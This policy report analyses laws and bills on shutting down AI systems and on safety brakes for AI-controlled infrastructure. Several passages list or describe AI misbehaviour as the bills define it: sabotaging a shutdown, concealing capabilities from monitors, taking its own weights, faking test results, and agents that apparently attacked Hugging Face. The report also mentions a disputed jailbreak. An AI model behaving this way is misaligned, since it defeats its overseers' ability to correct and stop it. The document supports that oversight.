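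Authority and motive are the least certain. Microsoft wants brakes that "the right people" will use quickly, and a utility has full authority over its own pumps, but its staff may still hesitate. If an operator disconnects an AI that turns out to be working properly, the utility loses money and the operator has to explain why, whereas waiting may cause no harm. PTC avoids this problem by braking automatically, and AI brakes should do the same wherever the trigger is clear. But managers would still decide whether to keep the brake switched on, and the lift owners and the Spanish railway show what can happen when that is left to them. In their 1918–1919 survey, Oakes and Dickinson also found a marked difference between places that strictly enforced their lift laws and places that didn't. In many parts of one state, few people seemed to know that the law required interlocks, and owners had often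 installed them only after hearing from an insurance inspector. In another state, every lift they examined had the required interlock.

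## Does any law require a brake on AI in infrastructure?

Almost no law requires one yet. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require a stop button, or something similar, in some AI systems used in infrastructure. Montana's legislature considered a fuller rule in 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. A California bill on human oversight of AI at state agencies died in August 2026. Older safety laws still apply whatever runs the equipment, so an American chemical plant must test its emergency shutdown system even if an AI sets the valves. But those laws deal with particular hazards and weren't written with AI controllers in mind.

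### The brake Montana deleted

Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced his Right to Compute Act in January 2025. Most of it limits what government may do, but one section put duties on anyone using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility, even in part. The first version of the bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), required these deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt, and to review and test a policy every year, including a fallback that would keep the facility running without the AI.

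The bill covered much of what a safety brake needs in three short paragraphs. It didn't define a "reasonable" time, which makes sense because a waterworks has far more time to respond than a power grid. Its main technical weakness was that it relied on human control, and a person would be too slow to respond on the grid. It also named no inspector and set no penalty.

An amended draft of *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) strikes out all three duties and lists Zolnikov himself as having requested the change. The bill's first committee passed the amended version on 25 February, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 212* (2025). The House approved it by 61 votes to 38, and the governor signed it on 16 April. As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the deployer "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and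 consider the NIST framework or a similar standard.

The amendment gives no reason for the change, and Zolnikov doesn't seem to have given one in public. Soon after the amendment, he told a reporter he wanted to "open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way", according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. A requirement to be able to switch AI off may have looked out of place in a bill about freedom from restrictions, or utilities and their suppliers may have objected.

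LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) still lists the bill under a title that includes the deleted duty, "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". After the amendment, the Daily Montanan reported that facilities would need a policy "to fall back on if there are issues", although the duty to have a fallback had already been removed. Anyone who checked only the title or the news would wrongly conclude that Montana has a law requiring a brake on AI in infrastructure.

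### What escapes the Montana act

Suppose the waterworks with the AI chlorine system is in Montana. Water treatment plants are on the act's list of facilities, so the next question is whether the AI is "critical". The AI is critical if its designers and users intend it to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in one. The act doesn't define a consequential decision.

The phrase also appears in Colorado's 2024 AI Act, where it means a decision about a person, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or a home. If a Montana court borrowed that meaning, the duty would not cover a chlorine dose or anything else an AI does to a pump or a circuit breaker. A court could instead use the ordinary meaning of the words, under which a dose that might make a whole town ill is surely consequential. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would leave the duty applying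 to almost nothing, but a utility that wanted to avoid the duty could argue for the first.

The list of exclusions could also exempt some AI used in infrastructure. AI intended for a "narrow procedural task" is exempt, and a supplier could argue that setting the dose of one pump is such a task. AI that detects departures from an earlier pattern of decisions is also exempt, which might cover some control-room monitoring tools. The exclusions also cover ordinary software, from calculators to spam filters, and include "networking" and "similar technologies". A telephone company might therefore say that AI rerouting its traffic is exempt, even though its switching offices are on the list of facilities.

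The oddest exclusion exempts technology that communicates in natural language to give information, make recommendations or generate content, if it comes with a policy forbidding users to generate unlawful content. Most commercial chatbots have such a policy. The exclusion probably covers a language model that advises control room staff, although CISA wants such models kept out of safety decisions.

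The list of facilities comes from a trespass law in the state's oil and gas code, and legislators wrote it to keep intruders off physical sites. The Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) lists 22 categories, including refineries, substations, dams, pump stations, prisons and cable television lines, but not hospitals, banks, data centres or traffic lights. Nobody seems to have adapted the list to the places where a faulty AI could do the most harm.

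A covered deployer has little to do. It must write a policy, but the act sets no deadline for writing it and doesn't require the deployer to follow or test it. The deployer must "consider" a standard but could then reject it. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. NIST tells organisations to assess the risks before they decide to use a system, whereas in Montana the duty starts once the AI is already running. The act also misnumbers an international standard, citing ISO/IEC 4200 where it presumably means 42001, and the mistake is now in the state's permanent code, in the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

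### The right to compute

The rest of the act protects the private ownership and use of computing for lawful purposes. Any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this is strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law in American courts. Courts generally reserve it for fundamental rights such as free speech, and the government bears the burden of proof.

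Zolnikov's amendment also changed the examples of compelling interests. One example in the first draft was making sure that AI-controlled infrastructure can be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted version mentions only making sure that a facility develops a risk management policy. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a state agency or a county could still defend a brake requirement in court. But it would have to convince the court that being able to shut down the AI is a compelling interest, a point the original wording would have settled. The legislature has more freedom because it can amend the statute.

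The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators and businesses together to write model laws, has published a version of the law for other states. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies the right almost word for word but leaves out the section on infrastructure, which contains the safety duty. It mentions a risk management policy only as an example of something a government might have a compelling interest in requiring. In a state that adopted the model law and nothing else, a power station run by AI wouldn't need even a risk management policy.

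New Hampshire has tried twice, with a proposed constitutional amendment in 2025 and a bill in 2026. The bill went to interim study, where legislatures often leave measures they don't want to pass, and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Arizona passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting the computing people do at home.

There is a reasonable case for the right. Computers are general-purpose machines, so a rule written for one dangerous use can easily restrict thousands of harmless ones. Strict scrutiny requires a government to say exactly what harm it wants to prevent and why a lighter rule wouldn't do. Zolnikov thought other states were acting out of "fear-mongering" and worried about helping large technology companies at the expense of open-source developers. Critics of Microsoft's licensing plan have a similar concern.

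The case is much weaker for infrastructure. A utility's computer can affect everyone who drinks the water, while what people compute on their own laptops mostly affects themselves. States have regulated boilers, dams and lifts for more than a century without having to meet strict scrutiny each time. Under a right to compute, an agency could order a new valve for a privately owned pump in the ordinary way, but would need a compelling case to order a switch on the computer that controls it. It is also hard to prove early on that a brake is necessary, because operators don't have to report which AI controllers they have, and the best evidence might come from an accident.

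A broad right to compute is compatible with a duty to keep infrastructure under human control. Zolnikov's first draft included both, and states that favor such a right could adopt that draft instead of ALEC's.

### The European Union's stop button

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest rules for permitted AI on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, point 2, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

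Article 14 requires the supplier (the "provider" in the Act) to design such a system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override its decisions. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk.

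Article 14 therefore requires something like a brake, but with two gaps. First, it asks for these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier can argue that its product doesn't need a stop button. Second, the safe state it describes is the AI system's, which may differ from the plant's. If the chlorine AI stops cleanly but the pump keeps running at the last dose the AI set, the supplier may have complied even though the water may be unsafe. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't require a utility to keep its old controller or rehearse running without the AI. Montana's first draft was better on both points.

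The EU is far ahead on enforcement. Suppliers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### Is an AI controller a "safety component"?

The stop button requirement applies to the chlorine system only if the system is a safety component. Under the Act, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property.

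In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment keeps both halves but narrows the first. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the supplier determines that purpose. The law's recitals (introductory notes) add that systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation have no safety function. A supplier could therefore market its chlorine AI as a way to save chemicals.

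The second half should still cover the chlorine system, because a wrong dose endangers people however the supplier describes the product. But a recital in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the plant or the public and are not necessary for the plant to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. Read strictly, the recital would make an AI that monitors a pump high-risk but not an AI that runs the pump, which needs a brake more. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the better argument is that the chlorine system is covered, though suppliers have a financial reason to disagree.

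A supplier can also claim an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, and Montana's act closely follows the European wording. In Europe, however, the supplier must document its assessment and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Official guidelines could settle some of these questions. The Act required the European Commission to publish them, with practical examples, by February 2026. They were still in draft that spring, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. The guidelines wouldn't bind the courts, but most suppliers would probably follow a clear example about a waterworks.

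### Why the rules will start late

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date for infrastructure and the other Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. The EU said it did this because the technical standards were late and member states hadn't set up the bodies to check compliance. This is a fair reason, because a supplier can't easily show that its stop button is good enough without an agreed test.

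A less visible exemption in the Act may matter more. High-risk systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product model, so a company that lawfully sells one chlorine controller in November 2027 may keep selling identical ones after the deadline without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could include those at some municipal waterworks, but a private utility could run an exempt system indefinitely.

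Because a significant change ends the exemption, suppliers also have a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make the AI safer. But AI products change quickly, and few suppliers will want to sell the 2027 version for long. A utility or other buyer signing a contract now can demand a stop function that meets Article 14, without waiting for either deadline.

### California's human in the loop

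Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 began in February 2025 as a one-sentence statement that the legislature intended to forbid AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB833 Compare Versions*, 2025). Under the bill's last version, a state agency using AI to run or oversee critical infrastructure would have needed a person to watch the system in real time and approve every action before it happened. Each agency would also have had to assess its systems once a year and give trained staff responsibility for them.

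Approval before every action is stricter than a brake, if people have time to give it. Where approval would be "substantially disruptive", the bill would have let the agency's own oversight staff replace it with periodic reviews of the AI's past actions. An AI that adjusts a power network every few seconds would almost certainly qualify for this exception, so the bill would have applied its weakest rule to the fastest systems, which most need an automatic brake. It did not require a stop function or a fallback.

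It also covered only state agencies. The chlorine system at a city's waterworks would have been exempt, and so would anything at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant owned by the private company PG&E. The AI tool at Diablo Canyon only searches documents. The chief executive of the tool's supplier said there was "no way in hell" that AI should be running the plant yet, according to a legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833*.

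The bill had little open opposition by the end. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. TechNet, an industry group, objected mainly to a separate duty to report AI incidents, within four hours in urgent cases, with a penalty of up to $500 for each week of delay. McNerney agreed to drop that part, which contained the bill's only penalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) suggests this removed the industry's main concern.

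Cost was harder to deal with. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year, and legislative staff thought the total for all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year. On 13 August 2026, six weeks after SB 833 was supposed to take effect, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill, along with many others (*Suspense File Hearing*, 2026). This ended its chances for the session. The committee gave no reason, but it advanced another McNerney bill on AI standards the same day, so general hostility to AI regulation is an unlikely explanation.

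The same committee analysis of the bill describes a survey in which California's Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems. All 198 that replied said no. Committee staff found this hard to reconcile with the AI they knew agencies were using, for example to detect wildfires and adjust traffic signals. The survey's definition may partly explain the answers. It concerned decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, credit or jobs, so an official could truthfully leave out an AI that controls traffic lights. Any state that regulates infrastructure with a definition written for such decisions will have the same problem.

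### South Korea's list

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that covers energy supply, drinking water production and the safe running of nuclear facilities, as well as hiring and lending. If an AI system in one of these fields could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, the business responsible must manage the system's risks, provide for human supervision and keep records of these measures.

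The Act doesn't specify a stop function or a tested fallback. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a waterworks that only uses a supplier's system may count as a user and have none of these duties. That is a serious gap for a safety brake, because only the waterworks can keep a spare controller and train the night shift. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small for a large supplier, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The ministry in charge can also order a company to correct or suspend a violation.

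Montana abandoned the draft that had the strongest duties of any measure below, and the EU law with the strongest penalties does not yet apply to infrastructure.

| | Montana, first draft | Montana, enacted | EU AI Act | California SB 833, last version | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Deployers | Deployers | Suppliers; some duties for deployers | State agencies | AI developers and businesses offering AI products or services |
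| What triggers it | AI controls a listed facility, even in part | The same, if the AI makes "consequential decisions" | AI is a safety component in listed infrastructure | AI runs, oversees or controls access to critical infrastructure | High-impact AI in a listed field, such as energy or drinking water |
| Stop function | Yes | No | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate | No; approval of each action or periodic review | Not specified; human supervision |
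| Testing | Yearly, including the fallback | No | By the supplier, before sale | Yearly assessment, with no test of a stop | Not specified |
| Fallback | Yes | No | Optional | No | Not specified |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None | Up to 30 million won |
| Date | Deleted in February 2025 | In force since April 2025 | 2 December 2027; later or never for some existing systems | Died in August 2026 | In force since January 2026; fines delayed |

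## Who should be able to order an AI model shut down?

No American law clearly lets an official order an AI model shut down. In June 2026, the government nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. Members of Congress have since proposed two kill-switch bills. One would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and the other would leave the decision to the company that sells the model.

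It matters more who can order a model shut down than who can apply a safety brake, because an official who stops a popular model affects everyone who uses it, possibly including hospitals, newspapers and the official's political opponents.

### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to write down in advance when it would carry one out. The state's attorney general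 could have sued a developer that broke the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the bill as a general law on AI risk, but it doesn't justify letting the largest models run without a way to shut them down.

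Newsom issued an executive order on AI in September 2026. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but imposing a duty like SB 1047's on private developers would still take a statute.

### The export order of June 2026

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It told the company to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

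The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak (a way round Fable's safeguards) that could help make a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that officials had asked the National Security Agency to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information.

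Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem. The administration was already in a separate dispute with the company over Pentagon contracts, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right because the government published no evidence.

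Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, which let lawyers see how poorly export law fitted the case. The letter covered foreigners from every country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China.

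It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable's users only receive answers to their questions and never see the model's weights. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply would be that a rival could ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that the same rules let companies give foreigners in the United States ready-to-run software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from it.

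Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the government was already backing down. Three days later, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after they began, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune reported that he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but this doesn't explain what had been wrong or what had changed.

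The government can already get a model shut down at any company that obeys its orders, but it has no standard for when to do so. Export law was also poorly suited to the task because it sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. The order took Mythos 5 away from infrastructure defenders for two weeks. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, called it "an own goal". If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, two weeks without the model might still have been worth it.

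### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Lieu and Moran presented their July bill as a response to both the export order and the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's office said Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) covers models developed with compute that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Its duties fall on a company that runs such a model, or a system containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A large cloud company that resells someone else's model could be covered, but a hospital that only uses one would not be. A company that only publishes its weights for download also seems to be exempt, because it doesn't have to run the model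 for anyone.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the head of CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how companies make their model weights available.

DHS would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring companies to have the technical means to stop a model producing answers, cut off its users, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. While writing the rule, DHS would have to consider a graduated approach. A company might slow the model or disable one of its abilities for a minor problem, and suspend the model or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version for a worse one.

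Suppose many waterworks use a covered model in their chlorine systems, and it starts sending unwanted commands. The mildest sensible order would stop it from controlling equipment but let it keep answering questions. If DHS shut the model down entirely, the developer might move the waterworks to last year's version, but it couldn't give them a spare controller or trained staff. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule, but the bill requires only that emergency orders be proportionate to the incident. Once an order arrives, the developer must warn users "to the extent practicable", so waterworks operators might not learn of the order until the model stops responding.

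DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
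- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

None of them counts if it happens during structured testing. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

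A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would verify. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours. DHS would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would be considered denied. The request would not suspend the order. This makes sense, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running for a week by filing a request. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. But the bill sets no expiration date for orders and doesn't require DHS to show the company its evidence.

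Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest covered company earns $500 million a year from its model, so $20 million is about two weeks of that revenue. But a company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, and a court order would probably be a stronger threat to the largest companies than the fine.

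### Would the bill have covered the incidents that prompted it?

*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, in Tom's Hardware, pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have counted under the bill because it happened during a test. The government might have argued that the testing exemption ended once the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. Congress could fix this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test. It should also clarify whether the bill's duties apply to models a company hasn't yet offered to anyone else, since dangerous behaviour may first appear in them.

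The June case fits badly too. Nobody reported deaths or large losses, and the model didn't resist a shutdown. DHS would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, though a jailbreak is something a user does to a model.

That argument might work, because the bill sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario. A coding assistant that fakes a test result to finish a task is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, and AI agents do this sort of thing often. An order would still have to be proportionate, so DHS couldn't reasonably shut down a whole model over one faked test. But companies would have to report every such case, and an official looking for a reason to act against a company would usually find one soon. Requiring a credible risk of serious harm would make the definition much safer.

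The bill also does not change export law, so an official could avoid all the new conditions by sending another "is informed" letter. To prevent a repeat of June, the sponsors would have to make the bill's procedure the only way to order a shutdown inside the United States.

### Senator Kennedy's emergency button

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wants to require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch. Under his AI Emergency Button Act, the company rather than the government would decide when to use it, Anews reported. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it.

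Kennedy's version lets the developer, which knows its own model best, act without waiting for an agency, and it gives no president a way to punish a company. But a company loses money whenever its model is off, so it may be slow to admit that something is wrong. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in July, so a law requiring a shutdown button would have changed nothing. The June dispute is a harder case for Kennedy, because officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and the company did not commit to doing so. Anthropic may have been right, but under Kennedy's bill nobody could have overruled it if it was wrong.

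Paul objected that AI would spread through the whole economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's thresholds would exempt most such software, since few medical programs cost $100 million in compute to develop and earn $500 million a year. Kennedy's bill would need equally definite limits, because sellers and courts could argue for years about which models are "advanced". A prescription program that depends on a frontier model would still stop when the model stops, even though the doctor has no duty under either bill. Hospitals therefore need a fallback, as waterworks do.

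Paul also thought it "would be crazy" to regulate an industry in one day on the Senate floor, as Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) recounts. He was right about the procedure, because unanimous consent leaves little room for debate or amendment, and hearings can find faults like those in the House bill. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, and Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Senators had already met technology executives in 2023 to sketch a plan for AI, and Congress had put no guardrails on AI development in the three years since. A committee with a deadline and a draft bill to work from would address both men's objections. Kennedy told Fox News there was "no appetite" for regulation among Senate Republicans, but they lose their majority in January.

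### Ministers' powers in Britain

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a broader power in an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament) would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down an AI system in a data centre, or the whole data centre, in "an AI security or operational emergency". The plan included emergency drills and a right to challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government didn't endorse it.

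The drills are a good idea that Lieu and Moran could copy. Closing a whole data centre is much harder to justify, because it would cut off every customer in the building, including those with no connection to the dangerous model. Britain also treats data centres themselves as critical infrastructure, so a minister who closed one to prevent an infrastructure failure might cause another.

Sobel's clause evidently failed in the House of Commons, because by September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was asking the House of Lords to add similar powers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that he called them a "vital safety net". In October the government instead tabled its own clause. Elle Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that this clause would give the government broad discretion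 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection is a milder power than a shutdown order, but ministers will struggle to know when to shut down a model they have never tested.

| Measure | Who decides | When | How a company could object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developer | In conditions the developer sets in advance | Not needed | Vetoed, September 2024 |
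| Export order on Anthropic | Commerce Department | When it sees a national-security reason to restrict exports | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Withdrawn after 18 days, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | After a covered incident | Request to DHS within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Introduced, July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company selling the model | When the company chooses | Not needed | Fast-track attempt blocked, September 2026 |
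| Sobel's amendment | UK minister | In an AI security or operational emergency | High Court | Not adopted in the Commons |

### Could a government abuse the power?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the fullest case against the House bill. He thinks a government is "very unlikely" to use such a law in time to stop a cyberattack, and far more likely to misuse it. In 2010 Congress considered an emergency switch for the internet and dropped the idea, partly because people feared it would threaten free speech. Thierer thinks a switch for AI raises the same First Amendment problem.

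He is probably right about speed. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. DHS could hardly have acted sooner, and under the bill a company could take another 15 days to report. The power to order a shutdown would be more useful in a longer emergency, such as when a public model keeps causing harm while its developer disputes the evidence. In a fast emergency, most of the benefit would come from the duty to have a working shutdown switch, provided the company watches its models closely enough to know when to use it.

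Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Thierer also described the Hugging Face agents as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". METR's later investigation contradicts this, since nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Thierer worries that a "false baseline of safety" would lead companies to do the minimum and stop competing to be safer. This can happen. Knight Capital had a trading limit, but it wasn't connected to anything. Still, a minimum doesn't hurt a company that already exceeds it, and the bill doesn't stop that company from advertising a better switch. The minimum would matter most for a company that now has no reliable switch. DHS could reduce the risk Thierer describes by requiring companies to demonstrate a shutdown every year, which the bill doesn't clearly require.

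Thierer also compares AI with drones, arguing that years of approvals held back American companies while China came to dominate the market. He adds that American law doesn't bind Chinese AI developers. The comparison is weak because the drone rules he describes required companies to get permission before flying, while the Kill Switch Act doesn't require permission to release a model. Supporters such as Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expect reliable shutdown to help American companies win cautious customers. But an arbitrary order could drive customers away. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight in June has a good reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve.

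The danger of abuse is the best argument against the bill, and it is hard to dismiss after the events of June. The government acted against one company on disputed evidence while its defence secretary was publicly celebrating that the Pentagon had thrown the company out. An administration that disliked a model's answers about an election could look for a technical reason to stop it. But the government acted in June without a kill-switch law, so rejecting the bill would leave it with that power and fewer conditions than the bill would set. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set proper standards and a defined process if Washington meant to switch models on and off. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

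Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill is fairly clear about who could order a shutdown, but it largely leaves DHS to decide what to shut off, and it is least clear about when a shutdown would be justified. Public support doesn't settle these questions. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted companies to have a guaranteed ability to shut down their models. Kennedy's bill would also require that ability, and voters who want it may not trust DHS to order a shutdown.

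Much of the June dispute was about a fact that someone could have checked. Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and the government thought Fable was unusually dangerous. An independent laboratory could have given the same program to Fable and to GPT-5.5 and compared the results, probably within a day or two. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The law could require DHS to get a written opinion from such a body and show it to the company. An official could still act first in a real emergency but would soon have to defend the decision.

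A time limit would also help. When an American federal court issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could apply the same limit to AI shutdowns and require DHS to persuade a judge that the danger continues in order to extend one. Under that rule, the restrictions on Fable would have needed a judge's approval on 26 June, four days before the government lifted them.

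## Could a shutdown order be carried out?

A developer that runs its own model and is willing to stop it could probably do so within hours, as Anthropic did in June when it withdrew Fable and Mythos from everyone. An order is much harder to carry out if the developer refuses, or if the model runs on machines the developer doesn't control. Officials would then have to turn to the companies that supply the computers, building, network and electricity. Most of these companies have only blunt ways to stop a model, and American law does little to make them act quickly.

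Before sending an order, officials would have to answer questions that Feldgoise and colleagues set out: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking one account or internet address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a test without its developer noticing may require several companies to act together.

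| Who acts | Narrow action | Broad action | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Block one account or job | Withdraw the model from everyone | Copies may be running on machines it doesn't control |
| Cloud provider | Disconnect the chips one customer rents | Suspend every customer running the model | It may not know which customers those are |
| Data-centre operator | Switch off one row of machines | Close the building | It may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time |
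| Network carriers | Block one internet address | Cut every connection to a site | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed route can defeat the block |
| Electricity utility | Usually none | Disconnect the site | Backup power, and no clear legal authority to act fast |

### The developer's switch

OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room in November 2026. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, each research job gets an ID, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks that the ID is still valid. To stop the job, a researcher or an automatic monitor cancels the ID. OpenAI put the check there, rather than in the jobs' own code, because researchers constantly change that code. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, just as a shutdown valve closes when it loses power.

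OpenAI says a cancelled job stops getting output from the model within 35 seconds. The software stores recent approvals to cope with the number of requests, so a cancelled job can continue briefly on an old one. Other programs in the job may keep running, but without the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or raised a false alarm.

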